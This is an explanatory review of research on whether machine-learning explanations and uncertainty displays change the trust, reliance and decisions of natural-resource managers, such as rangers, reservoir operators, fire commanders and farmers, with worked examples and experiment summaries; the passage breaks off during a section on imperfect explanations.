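# Explanations, uncertainty displays and trust: does interpretable machine-learning advice change the decisions of natural-resource managers?

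## What managers are shown, and how trust and reliance are measured

Natural-resource managers, such as park wardens, reservoir operators, fire commanders and farmers, decide what happens to land, rivers, fires, wildlife, fisheries or crops, and do not specialise in modelling. Many of them now receive recommendations from machine-learning models, programs that find patterns in past data and use them to predict new cases. A recommendation is any model output that someone offers a manager as a basis for action, whether a prediction, a risk map or a proposed action. It usually arrives through a decision support tool, software that presents data, predictions or options to a person making a management decision. *Meeting the moment* (Manley, Povak and colleagues, 2026) traces these tools in forestry back to the 1970s, when they mostly handled narrow problems such as timber-harvest scheduling.

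Many machine-learning models are too complicated to understand directly, so developers often add an explanation, which is information about why the model gave a particular output, such as the inputs that counted most. They expect explanations to earn trust and improve decisions. The Bureau of Reclamation, the US dam agency, promised in *Water Supply Forecast Rodeo* (2023), its announcement of a forecasting contest, that more accurate and explainable forecasts, with a better account of their uncertainty, would leave water managers "better equipped to operate facilities for high flows". The effects on trust, use and decisions need separate evidence, because a manager may like an explained forecast better but not act on it, or may act on it more often and make worse decisions.

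### Four decisions

In late 2018, Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia had 72 rangers to patrol 4,300 square kilometres by motorbike. Someone had to decide where to send each patrol, and poachers hide their snares well enough that rangers can miss them at close range.

A reservoir operator decides how much water to release before a storm or the spring melt. Releasing too little risks a flood downstream, and releasing too much leaves less for irrigation and hydropower in summer. A poster by Read, Frans and colleagues (2025), *Integration and Evaluation of Operational Machine Learning Hydrological Forecasts in Reclamation Regions*, shows that a week before a storm in December 2025, machine-learning forecasts indicated more inflow than one reservoir could store.

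A wildfire commander chooses the fire line, which is the cleared strip, road or river where crews will try to stop the fire. A line along a ridge close to the flames would save more forest, but crews may not finish it in time. A road five kilometres back is safer, but using it gives up everything in between. A model fitted to the edges of past fires can estimate the chance that a fire will stop at each ridge or road.

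A maize grower decides in spring how much nitrogen fertiliser to apply, without knowing how much rain will fall. Too little reduces the yield, while too much wastes money and the excess washes into streams. If a model's recommendation is 150 kilograms per hectare and the grower had planned 180, the grower may reject it simply because it came from a program. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, which means preferring human advice to algorithmic advice that is at least as good.

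### From ranger records to a patrol

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes every step of the patrol decision. Its system, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS), starts with the snares, camps, cartridges and animals that rangers record on patrol, each with a GPS position. The researchers divided the sanctuary into one-kilometre squares and marked whether rangers had found signs of poaching in each square during each two-month period of the dry season. They added facts about each square, such as its terrain, its distance from rivers, roads and villages, and how far rangers had patrolled it in the preceding period. Only 76 of the 30,569 records in six years of dry-season data showed signs of poaching.

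A record of "nothing found" is weak evidence that a square had no poaching if rangers barely patrolled it. The researchers therefore trained a set of classifiers, each on data that excluded negative records below a different threshold of patrol effort, and combined their predictions. The classifiers used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives a variance along with each prediction. For every square, the combined model estimated the chance that rangers would detect poaching there, given a certain amount of patrolling, and gave a score for how uncertain that prediction was.

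For the field test, the researchers averaged the predictions over 3 km by 3 km blocks and discarded the half of the blocks that rangers had patrolled most. They then picked five blocks each of high, medium and low predicted risk, following the park manager's criteria, such as closeness to roads. The rangers received only the GPS coordinates of each block's centre and a request to target those places, with no risk score, explanation or indication of uncertainty. The researchers withheld the risk class so that it would not bias the search.

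Suppose now that the sanctuary used the system routinely, and that its commander received one high-risk block with something more attached. (The figures in the rest of this example are invented.)

An interpretable model is one simple enough to read directly. A short decision tree might contain the rule that a block is high risk if it is less than two kilometres from a road and has not been patrolled in the last two months. The commander could read the whole model, see that this block met the rule, and object that the rains had washed the road away. The Srepok model cannot be read this way because it combines ten classifiers, each of which combines smaller models.

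For a model like that, developers can calculate an explanation afterwards. The most common method in the projects described here is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which calculates how much each input contributes to a prediction. Suppose the model's average prediction is a 4 per cent chance of finding snares, and its prediction for this block is 19 per cent. SHAP divides the 15-point difference among the inputs. Closeness to a road might add 7 points, the lack of recent patrols 5 and animal density 4, while distance from the nearest village subtracts 1. In principle, the method adds the inputs to the model in every possible order and averages the change in the prediction when each input is added, though in practice software uses shortcuts.

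The commander who knows about the washed-out road can now see that the prediction depends on it. But the contributions describe the model's arithmetic, not the poachers' behaviour, and the chart looks just as tidy when the prediction is wrong. *Toward a taxonomy of trust for probabilistic machine learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) separates four steps at which an analysis can fail: turning the real-world goal into a question about particular data, choosing the mathematical model, applying an algorithm, and implementing it in code. A SHAP chart is computed from the finished model, so if rangers overlooked most of the snares in one valley, the model will have learned that there is little poaching there, and the chart will not show that snares were missed.

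An explanation can also present past cases that resemble the current one (an example-based explanation) or give the prediction under a changed input (a what-if explanation). For example, a what-if explanation might show that this block's risk would have been 11 per cent with a patrol last month. All of these explanations are local, meaning they concern a single output, whereas a global explanation ranks the inputs by their importance across the whole park.

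Water managers have seen more elaborate versions. In the Bureau of Reclamation's contest, Christoph Molnar won the prize for explainability with a forecast summary for the Owyhee River. Its SHAP charts explained the gap between the forecast and the historical average, the change since the previous forecast, and the width of the uncertainty range. A panel of technical experts judged the entries on usefulness, clarity, rigour and innovation (Moshontz and Qi, *Meet the winners of the Forecast and Final Prize Stages*). The contest did not test whether reading the summaries would change water managers' decisions.

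An uncertainty display presents how far the outcome may differ from the prediction, as a probability, a range or a set of scenarios. Two blocks may both carry a predicted risk of 19 per cent, one with a range of 15 to 23 in a well-patrolled sector and the other with a range of 3 to 50 in a sector that rangers hardly visit. PAWS does calculate such uncertainty, but its route planner consumes the result. The planner scores a square as

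$$U = g - \beta\, g\, \nu,$$

where *g* is the predicted chance of detecting poaching, *ν* the uncertainty score on a scale from 0 to 1, and *β* a setting, also between 0 and 1, for how cautious the plan should be. With *g* = 0.30, *ν* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, the square counts for only 0.15, and patrols tend to go elsewhere. A commander who saw the uncertainty might prefer the reverse and send a team to the little-known sector in order to learn about it, a use that Xu and colleagues themselves suggest for their uncertainty maps.

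Readers can also misread a display. The charts in the National Water and Climate Center's *Water Supply Forecast Charts User Guide* (2023) plot exceedance probabilities for a river beside its historic flows. The 90 per cent exceedance value is the volume that the river should exceed nine times in ten, so it is the low, cautious number, but a reader could take "90 per cent" to mean a high flow.

### Trust, reliance and the quality of a decision

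Stated trust is the confidence people say they have in a system. Researchers usually measure it with a rating scale, for instance by asking an operator how strongly she agrees, from 1 to 7, that she can depend on a forecast. Reliance is how far people's decisions follow the system's advice, so measuring it requires a record of those decisions. Either can be high while the other is low. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people may rate a system highly because it agrees with them, and may have to rely on a system they do not trust. For example, an operator whose rule book prescribes the official forecast has to use it whether or not she trusts it.

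Calibrated trust rises and falls with the actual reliability of the advice, so researchers need the advice's track record as well as trust ratings to measure it. More trust is not in itself a good result. For example, seasonal runoff forecasts generally improve between January and April, as more of the snow is already on the ground, so an operator with calibrated trust would report more confidence in the April forecast. If the operator rates both forecasts 6 out of 7, the ratings do not reflect that improvement.

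Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the advice. It cannot be used to tell whether the advice changed a decision, because a manager who would have sent a patrol north anyway also agrees with a recommendation to go north. Experimenters therefore tend to ask for a first answer, show the advice and then ask for a final answer. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used this procedure.

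He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for several finer measures that compare a person's answers before and after seeing the advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, so a manager who switches in 7 of 10 such cases scores 0.7. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps a right first answer when the advice is wrong, and a manager who does so in 4 of 10 cases scores 0.4. These measures are harder to obtain outside the laboratory because few operators write down a planned release before they look at the forecast.

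Decision quality is how good a choice was by a standard that does not depend on whether the choice followed the advice. For a fertiliser rate, the standard could be profit after the cost of nitrogen, measured over many fields and seasons because a sensible rate can still lose money in a drought year. The standard should also be independent of the model. Xu and colleagues report that planning with uncertainty raised the detection of snares by 30 per cent on average, but they calculated that figure by scoring the patrol plans with the formula for *U* above. The cautious plan already maximises *U*, so it was almost certain to score higher. The figure describes computed plans, not the number of snares rangers found.

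### The weight of advice

Many management decisions concern an amount, so that nobody simply accepts or rejects the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that, of the usual measures of reliance on a recommendation, only the weight of advice extends to such answers. It is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person moves after seeing the advice:

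$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

An operator plans to release 40 units of water, receives advice to release 60 and settles on 45. She has moved 5 of the 20 units between her plan and the advice, a ratio of 0.25. The other rows of the table vary the same case.

| First plan | Advice | Final choice | Weight of advice | What happened |
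|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 45 | 0.25 | She moved a quarter of the way |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 0 | She kept her plan |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 1 | She adopted the advice |
| 40 | 60 | 35 | −0.25 | She moved away from the advice |
| 40 | 42 | 45 | 2.5 | She overshot advice close to her plan |
| 40 | 40 | 45 | undefined | The advice equalled her plan |

The last two rows cause practical problems. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that the ratio becomes unstable when the advice lies near the first estimate, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that it is undefined when the two are equal. The ratio therefore cannot measure reliance in an interesting case, when a manager's own judgement already matched the model. Experimenters commonly replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, as in *GPT has become financially literate* (2023), a study of financial advice that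 credits the measure to Harvey and Fischer (1997).

No single weight is correct in every case. If the operator averages her own estimate and the advice, weighting each by how precise she believes it to be (precision is the inverse of variance), a formula in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* shows what her weights imply. Giving the advice a weight of *w* implies that she believes it is *w*/(1 − *w*) times as precise as her own estimate, so a weight of 0.25 implies that she believes it is one third as precise. Only the past errors of the operator and the model can show whether this is sound judgement or stubbornness.

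### A hundred yes-or-no decisions

In another invented example, a model makes recommendations for 100 decisions on whether to hold a fire line at a given place, and 80 of them are right. One group of managers sees only the recommendations, and a comparable group also sees explanations. Because each decision is yes or no, a manager who rejects a wrong recommendation decides correctly.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
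|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, of 80 | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 20 | 8 | 18 |
| All recommendations followed, of 100 | 68 | 94 |
| Correct decisions | 60 + 12 = 72 | 76 + 2 = 78 |
| Correct decisions if managers always follow | 80 | 80 |

With the explanation, the managers almost stopped telling good advice from bad. They followed 95 per cent of the right recommendations and 90 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with 75 and 40 per cent without it. A developer could still truthfully report that the explanation raised reliance from 68 to 94 per cent and accuracy from 72 to 78 per cent. Both groups were less accurate than the advice alone. Rejecting advice improves accuracy only where the advice is more likely to be wrong than right, and both groups rejected more right recommendations than wrong ones (20 against 12 without the explanation, and 4 against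 2 with it).

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue for separating how often people follow advice from how well they tell cases apart. A rough way to do that here is to compare each group with managers who follow the same number of recommendations, picked at random. Following 68 at random would produce 60.8 correct decisions on average, so the first group's discernment added about 11 correct decisions. Following 94 at random would produce 76.4, so the second group's discernment added fewer than 2. The explanation helped by getting managers to follow a fairly good model more often, and simply telling them to follow it would have helped more.

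With the explanation, managers rejected right advice in 16 fewer cases and followed wrong advice in 10 more. That is a net gain of six decisions only if all errors count equally. If following wrong advice does more than 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting right advice, as it may when crews are standing on the line, the managers with the explanation did worse.

### Four questions for any study

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people, many of them paid online workers. Explanations are supposed to help people use knowledge that is missing from the model, such as a manager may have of a particular river or fire, but these participants had no such knowledge to use.

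Much of the evidence on managers concerns older statistical or simulation models. For instance, the *User Manual* for a forecasting system at the US Natural Resources Conservation Service presents an explainable machine-learning ensemble as the successor to a linear regression method, the agency's main model since the early 1990s. Managers' long experience with the regression is evidence about forecasts, but only indirect evidence about machine learning. Seven of the 22 reviewed experiments simulated a model instead of using a working one.

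To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to give the same advice with and without it. Comparing explained advice with no advice mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the advice itself. In Srepok, the researchers varied the predicted risk of the blocks but did not tell the rangers what it was, so the snares found there are evidence about the model's accuracy, not about explanations.

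A study may measure participants' opinions, their choices in a simulated task, or their real decisions with water, crews or fertiliser at stake. If it measures choices, it matters whether the researchers checked only that participants followed the advice, or also that they followed it in the right cases and got a better result.

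## When an explanation can improve a decision: the theory

In the *Nature Geoscience* article *Explainability can foster trust in artificial intelligence in geoscience*, Dramsch, Kuglitsch and colleagues (2025) argue that methods for revealing how a model reaches its results could build trust and encourage wider adoption. They reason that as a model becomes more complex, people may find its predictions harder to understand in physical terms, even if those predictions improve. In a critical situation such as a natural hazard, people who do not understand a model may not trust its results, and so may not use it.

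Explanations can improve management through trust only if they raise trust, greater trust leads managers to use the model more, and greater use improves decisions. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. An accurate explanation of a poor model should lower trust. For example, a geologist who learns that a landslide model relies on the date of the satellite image has good reason not to use it. A reservoir operator may trust a forecast and still have to follow a release schedule that doesn't take it into account. Following a model more often improves decisions only if the model is better than the judgement it replaces.

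Some of the article's findings do not fit the argument well. *Unlocking the black box*, an account of the article by Dramsch's employer, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), reports that 25.5 per cent of research papers mention AI but only 6.1 per cent mention explainable AI. In natural hazards and surveying, practitioners prioritise explainability only when paying users or funding agencies require it. If a lack of explanations were the main barrier to adoption, developers who wanted more users would have a reason to provide explanations without being asked. However, developers may misjudge what their users want.

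### When a changed belief changes an action

Suppose a fruit grower hears in the afternoon that there is a 30 per cent chance of a damaging frost overnight. Protecting the blossom costs 20 units of money, and a frost would destroy 100 units' worth of unprotected fruit. Meteorologists analyse such choices with the cost-loss model. Let *C* be the cost of protection, *L* the loss if harm comes and nobody has protected against it, and *p* the probability of harm. If protection always works, acting costs *C* whatever the weather does, while not acting costs *pL* on average. The grower should therefore protect when

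$$pL > C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Her threshold is 20/100, or 0.2. At a 30 per cent chance of frost, protecting costs 20 and not protecting costs an average of 30, so she should protect. A forecast of only the most likely outcome would be "no frost". It would be right on seven such nights in ten, but a grower who followed it would lose an average of 10 units a night more than one who protected. The rule needs a probability, which an uncertainty display can supply but a list of important inputs cannot. Researchers have used decision games to study whether water managers use probabilities in this way.

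If an explanation moves the grower's belief from 0.30 to 0.45, she feels surer of her decision but still protects the blossom. If it moves her belief to 0.10 instead, she leaves the blossom unprotected because the expected loss is now only 10. A researcher who asked about her confidence would record an effect in both cases, but her action would change only in the second.

The size of the benefit depends on how often the explanation changes her action. Suppose it always moves her belief to either 0.45 or 0.10, and both values are accurate. Her beliefs must average out at the original 0.30, so she ends up at 0.45 four times in seven and at 0.10 three times in seven. She saves 10 units on each night at 0.10, or about 4.3 units a night overall. An explanation that only moved her belief between 0.25 and 0.45 would save nothing, because it would not change her action. If she moves to 0.10 when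 the chance is really still 30 per cent, she gives up worthwhile protection and loses 10 units on average.

An explanation such as a SHAP chart contains no new measurement of the weather, so it can make the grower's estimate more accurate only in combination with something she already knows. For instance, the chart might show that the frost forecast depends heavily on one weather station, and she might know that the station's thermometer has read too cold since the autumn.

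Explaining a prediction also differs from explaining a recommended action. Cox (2021), in *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions*, notes that most research on explainable AI has dealt with observations and predictions. Explaining a recommendation also requires the available actions, their effects on the outcome and the decision-maker's preferences. A chart of weather inputs can explain the 30 per cent, but not the advice to protect the blossom, because a neighbour whose protection costs 35 should do nothing given the same forecast and chart.

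An input can also predict an outcome without causing it. Cox describes a data set in which fathers' heights statistically "explain" about 7.5 per cent of the variation in their adult children's heights. The same pattern could arise if only the mother's height mattered and tall men tended to marry tall women. Similarly, a patrol commander who sees that closeness to a road raised the predicted risk of snares cannot conclude that closing the road would reduce snaring.

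### What it takes to beat the advice

Advocates often hope that an explanation will let a manager catch the model's mistakes. For yes-or-no decisions with equally costly errors, there is a simple condition for this to pay off. Let the advice be right with probability *a*. After reading the explanations, the manager rejects a share *h* of the wrong advice and a share *f* of the right advice. With only two options, her accuracy is

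$$a(1-f) + (1-a)h.$$

The first term is the right advice she accepts, and the second is the wrong advice she rejects. Always following the advice would give an accuracy of *a*. She does better than that only if the errors she corrects outnumber the ones she introduces, (1 − *a*)*h* > *af*, which rearranges to

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The ratio *h*/*f* is how many times more likely she is to reject wrong advice than right advice. She needs a higher ratio when the model is better, because there is less wrong advice to catch and more right advice to reject by mistake. The table shows the example of a manager who rejects half of the wrong advice and a tenth of the right advice, a ratio of 5.

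| Accuracy of the advice | *h*/*f* must exceed | Her accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.74 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.88 |

Although her ability to tell good advice from bad is the same in every row, it adds 14 percentage points to the mediocre model and subtracts 7 from the best one. The managers in the earlier example of 100 fire-line decisions had ratios of 2.4 without the explanation and 2 with it, both below the 4 they needed.

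If following wrong advice does *k* times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the manager can divide the required ratio by *k*. Suppose a model advises the fruit grower to leave her blossom unprotected and is right 95 per cent of the time. If she rejects that advice before a frost, she saves 80 units, because she spends 20 on protection instead of losing 100. If she rejects it before a mild night, she wastes 20. So *k* is 4, and the ratio she needs falls from 19 to 4.75. This is the best argument for letting managers overrule a very accurate model, because even a fairly crude way of detecting an error is worth having when that error would be disastrous.

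The condition is harder to meet when there are more than two options. A fire commander choosing among five lines may correctly reject the recommended one and still pick the wrong line from the other four. If she finds the right line only half the time after rejecting bad advice, the ratio she needs doubles.

Chance makes it harder too, because some advice turns out wrong for reasons nobody could have foreseen, and the manager will reject it no more often than correct advice. If half the errors of a model with 95 per cent accuracy are of this kind, she must be more than 37 times as likely to reject the detectable errors as to reject correct advice.

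For the same reason, *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to defining appropriate reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance, because it can't be judged until the outcome is known. If a grower follows advice to protect her blossom whenever the chance of frost is 30 per cent, the protection will turn out to be unnecessary on seven nights in ten, although her decision was sensible every time. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, in which a person follows the advice when it can be expected to do better than her own judgement. This is fairer to the manager, but measuring it requires a good estimate of how well she and the model each perform in similar cases.

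Doing better than the advice is also only half of what Fok and Weld call complementary performance, in which the person and the model together do better than either would alone. The result still depends on the manager's own skill. In Fok and Weld's example, an image classifier is right only 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations let people tell perfectly when it is right. Avery, who is 80 per cent accurate alone, reaches 82 per cent with its help, while Blake, who is 50 per cent accurate alone, reaches only 55 per cent. Both detect every error, but they must still solve the 90 per cent of cases the classifier gets wrong unaided.

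### Advice that a manager can check

How could anyone achieve a high ratio of *h* to *f*? Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the advice is correct. Their clearest case is a model that predicts whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit and, if so, highlights one. Finding a path takes a long search, but following a highlighted one takes seconds. If the path is good, the person can accept the answer. If it runs through a wall, she still has to search the maze herself, because a good path may exist elsewhere. Without the highlighted path, she would have to trust the answer blindly or solve the maze herself.

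A chart of the most important inputs offers no such check. On their account, its faithfulness to the model matters little for a single decision if the reader still cannot tell whether the answer is right. An explanation can also make a wrong answer look plausible. A chart showing deep snow makes a forecast of heavy spring runoff look sensible, even in a year when dry soil will soak up much of the melt. A correct prediction can also come with an explanation that seems implausible. If poachers now come by river, a commander who rejects a prediction of snares because the nearby road is washed out will miss the snares.

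Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed checking, people and model together outperformed either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three they did just as well when people saw only the recommendation and the model's confidence. This pattern fits the argument, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking. Four of the five successes were also question-answering tasks, which differ from predicting a fire or a flood because a passage of text can contain the answer.

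A manager can rarely check a prediction before it is too late to use it, but she can often check whether the inputs are correct and whether the proposed action is feasible. For example, a commander who receives a recommended fire line can ask a crew whether the road is passable and whether they can finish clearing the line before the fire arrives. If the line is impossible to build, she can reject it even though she cannot check the model's estimate that the fire would stop there.

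Showing the alternatives to a recommendation may also help. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. They conjecture that highlighting only the path to the recommended exit would not help much, but highlighting the shortest path to each exit would, because people could compare them. By the same reasoning, a wildfire commander would learn more from three possible containment lines, each with its construction time and estimated chance of holding, than from a detailed justification of one.

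Checking also requires knowledge, such as knowledge of local conditions. Suppose a model recommends whether to patrol each of 100 blocks and gets 80 right. In 10 of the blocks, the recommendation depends on a road that a flood has destroyed, and the model is wrong about 8 of those. A commander who knows about the flood and rejects exactly those 10 recommendations corrects 8 errors and introduces 2, so 86 decisions are correct. Her *h* is 8/20 and her *f* is 2/80, a ratio of 16, although she has no general talent for spotting bad predictions.

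The explanation can show her which recommendations depended on the road. Without it, she might overrule the model where the road made no difference. An explanation can also stop a manager from counting the same fact twice. A reservoir operator who knows that heavy snow fell in late March may want to raise her runoff estimate above the forecast. If the explanation shows that the model already included that snow, she should leave the forecast alone. But managers can also use local knowledge as an excuse to dismiss an explanation. Fok and Weld point out that an explanation that matches a person's intuitions can reinforce confirmation bias, and that the person may explain away one that does not.

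### Policies small enough to read

A manager who can read the whole model does not need a separate explanation of each output. Iadine Chadès and her colleagues have tried to make this possible in adaptive management, where managers act under uncertainty and learn from the results. They work with Markov decision processes, which are optimisation models rather than machine-learning models. Specialists build them from ecological theory, data and expert opinion. Each model has a set of possible states of the system, a set of available actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward. Its solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state.

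A policy can be correct and still be unreadable. One model of two endangered species, the sea otter and the northern abalone (a shellfish), has 819 states, each combining a number of otters with a density of abalone. Managers can introduce otters, prevent poaching, control the otters, or divide their effort between the last two. Ferrer-Mestres, Dietterich and colleagues (2020), in *Solving K-MDPs*, report that such policies puzzled the experts they worked with, and that managers rarely applied them. They proposed reducing a model to at most *K* states. Their best-performing method works as follows:

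1. Solve the full model to find the best action in each state *s* and the state's value *V\**(*s*), which is the total future reward expected from there, with later rewards counting for less.
2. Choose a bin width *d*. Put two states in the same group if they have the same best action and if *V\**/*d*, rounded up, gives the same whole number.
3. Adjust *d* until there are no more than *K* groups.
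4. Average the probabilities and rewards within each group, and solve the resulting small model to get one action per group.
5. Apply those actions in the full model and find the state where they lose the most value compared with the original policy.

The third step of the original program was flawed. It searched for *d* by repeated halving, which assumes that wider bins always mean fewer groups. *Windowed A-K-MDP* (Yang, Cho and Chadès, 2026) gives a counterexample with two states that share a best action and have values of 2 and 3. A width of 1.5 puts them together, a width of 2 separates them, and a width of 3 puts them together again. The halving search could therefore miss better groupings. A more thorough search reduced the loss in 25 of 33 test cases and matched the old result in the other 8.

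Simplifying a model can cause little loss of value. Yang and colleagues cite the original result for the otter model, which reduced 819 states to 10 and lost 2.8 per cent of the value. A later preprint, *Interpretable Solutions for Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, reports 5 states and a loss of 1 per cent for the same problem. But groups of states that preserve value may mean nothing to a manager, so Ferrer-Mestres and Chadès (2021), in *Solving constrained K-Markov decision processes*, let the user specify which states belong together. They tried this on the otter model and on a model of wolf culling with 2,000 states, one for each possible number of wolves.

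| Model | Groups | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 9, chosen by the algorithm | 0% |
| Wolves | 3, divided at 800 and 1,500 wolves | 20% |
| Wolves | 4, each spanning 500 wolves | 33.4% |
| Wolves | 5, each spanning 400 wolves | 15.7% |
| Otters and abalone | 2, divided at 200 otters | 9.46% |
| Otters and abalone | 3, divided at 200 and 3,500 otters | 1.65% |

The four-group wolf policy did worse than the three-group one, so the position of the boundaries matters as well as their number. Round-number boundaries are easy to remember, but if a group spans the point where the best action changes, the manager will take the wrong action on one side of that point. The three-group otter policy loses little performance and fits in a sentence: introduce otters when there are fewer than 200, prevent poaching up to 3,500, and above that divide the effort between preventing poaching and controlling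 otters.

Managers may also be unsure how the system they manage works. For the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird, four experts gave different predictions of how the population would respond to management. The exact solution contained 11,644 vectors, each linking an action to its expected value under the four experts' models. Ferrer-Mestres, Dietterich and colleagues (2021), in *K-N-MOMDPs*, cut these to 6 and kept at least 98 per cent of the value. The simplified policy can be read as a plan. If the finch's chance of persistence is low, managers begin by improving fire and grazing management. If it becomes high, they continue, and provide nest boxes if it later falls. If it stays low, they control feral cats, and if that fails too, they return to fire and grazing management. In a second case, the release of modified mosquitoes to prevent dengue, the simplified policy kept 91 per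 cent of the value.

A small loss is worth accepting if managers follow the simpler policy more often. Suppose current practice achieves 60 per cent of the best possible value and the full policy achieves 100 per cent. A simplified policy that loses 2.8 per cent does better overall if managers follow it about 8 per cent more often than the full one. If it loses 15.7 per cent, they would have to follow it about 65 per cent more often.

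Nobody in this line of work has provided those rates. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues called their finch policy easy to interpret but left it to future work to assess this with domain experts and behavioural scientists. Monash University's *explainability and compact representation k mdps*, an undated student project that Chadès co-supervises, aims to measure interpretability. In 2026 Yang and colleagues still warned that neither a small number of states nor a small loss establishes that people can interpret a policy. For example, in the 2024 preprint, a seven-dimensional problem of choosing nature reserves remained hard to interpret even after a large reduction in states.

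*A general optimal adaptive framework for managing a threatened species* (Nicol, Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues, 2022) brought this work closer to managers by putting a simplified strategy into an interactive application. The application was tried on a case of foxes threatening a marsupial. One action was a good choice across the range of uncertainty, so learning more about the system had little value. The same is true in the cost-loss model for the fruit grower whose belief never falls below 0.2.

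### Uses that do not depend on a better choice

Explanations can be useful even if they never improve a manager's decision, because developers use them to find faults in their models. ECMWF says explanations can expose problems such as spurious correlations in the data and oversensitivity to slight changes in satellite images. Fok and Weld think explanations may be better suited to this kind of work than to individual decisions. This makes sense because a developer can compare hundreds of explanations with known outcomes and look for a pattern, while a manager sees one explanation before knowing the outcome. Any fault the developer corrects also stays corrected for every later user.

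Explanations can also help an agency justify its decisions. An agency that releases water and floods a farm may have to answer to the farmer, an auditor or a court, and a record of what the forecast depended on helps it do so even if every operator would have released the same amount without it. Fok and Weld say the European Union's data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions that affect them. Explanations may also teach operators something about the river system, such as a link between snow and runoff that they had overlooked and could then use without the model.

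## Controlled experiments on explanations

If Fok and Weld are right, an explanation improves decisions mainly when people can use it to check the advice. Experiments can test this by varying the explanation and counting correct decisions. Most participants are not managers, but in some experiments they identify mushrooms, birds or mammals, which is fairly close to what a ranger might do.

### Picking mushrooms with an app

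Computer scientists and psychologists at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria, built a fictitious phone app called Forestly around a working image-recognition model. Participants imagined they were gathering mushrooms for a stew. For each photograph, they saw the app's prediction, then decided whether the mushroom was edible and whether to pick it. The researchers chose species with look-alikes. The edible parasol mushroom, for example, resembles the death cap, and about 30 grams of death cap can kill a person.

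Every version of the app listed the most likely species with a percentage for each and gave an overall edibility score, so all participants had an uncertainty display. In the first experiment, half of the 410 online participants also saw two kinds of explanation. A heat map, made with Grad-CAM, showed the parts of the photograph that most influenced the prediction, and nearest neighbours showed the known photographs that the model treated as most similar to the new one. Separately, half of the participants received a general lesson on how the AI worked.

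Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, report that participants who saw explanations made better decisions and trusted the app more appropriately. A general lesson on how AI models work had no effect on performance, and neither did prior knowledge of mushrooms or AI. People seem to have benefited from evidence about the specific mushroom in front of them.

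The team then repeated the experiment at an arts festival in Linz, where visitors searched an artificial forest for ten model mushrooms and scanned them with a tablet. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the team's overview, reports that 466 people visited and 328 provided usable data. Visitors who saw explanations again made significantly more correct decisions, but some of the earlier results for self-reported trust and ratings of the app did not recur. The ten mushrooms were those on which answers had varied most in the first experiment. Explanations have the most room to help in such cases, so they would probably help less on an ordinary walk in the woods.

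A third experiment, with 501 people online, compared the explanations separately. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* describes the three methods: heat maps, nearest neighbours (similar photographs), and a new type that linked highlighted regions to concepts such as parts of a mushroom. The nearest neighbours helped most. Festival visitors had likewise told the team that they mostly looked at the similar photographs and found the heat maps hard to use.

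The difference makes sense if explanations help by letting people check the model's advice. A person who sees a photograph of a known parasol mushroom beside the new one can compare the caps and stems. A heat map may show that the cap influenced the model's prediction, but she still has to know what a parasol's cap looks like.

The researchers had also sorted the explanations by hand into reassuring ones, which made the prediction look sensible, and worrying ones, such as a heat map that highlighted only the background. Nearest neighbours and concepts were particularly effective when a reassuring explanation accompanied a correct prediction or a worrying one accompanied an error. Developers cannot ensure that explanations match predictions in this way. If a model mistakes a death cap for a parasol because the two look alike, the nearest neighbours it shows may well be photographs of parasols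 that look just like the death cap, which would make the error look sensible.

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists the birds that people in its experiments most often got wrong among the hardest images. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, the most common error was accepting the label "western gull" for a California gull, which 21 users did. The two gulls are so similar that a photograph of one does little to rule out the other.

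### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation can be wrong even when the advice is right, for example if an app identifies a bird correctly but its explanation mentions a white throat that the bird does not have. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) tested the effect of such errors with 136 people who identified bird species with AI support. The researchers recruited bird-watchers through Audubon Society groups and other participants through the online platform Prolific, then used a test to divide them into experts and non-experts. Half of the experts and half of the non-experts received explanations in words, and the rest received example images.

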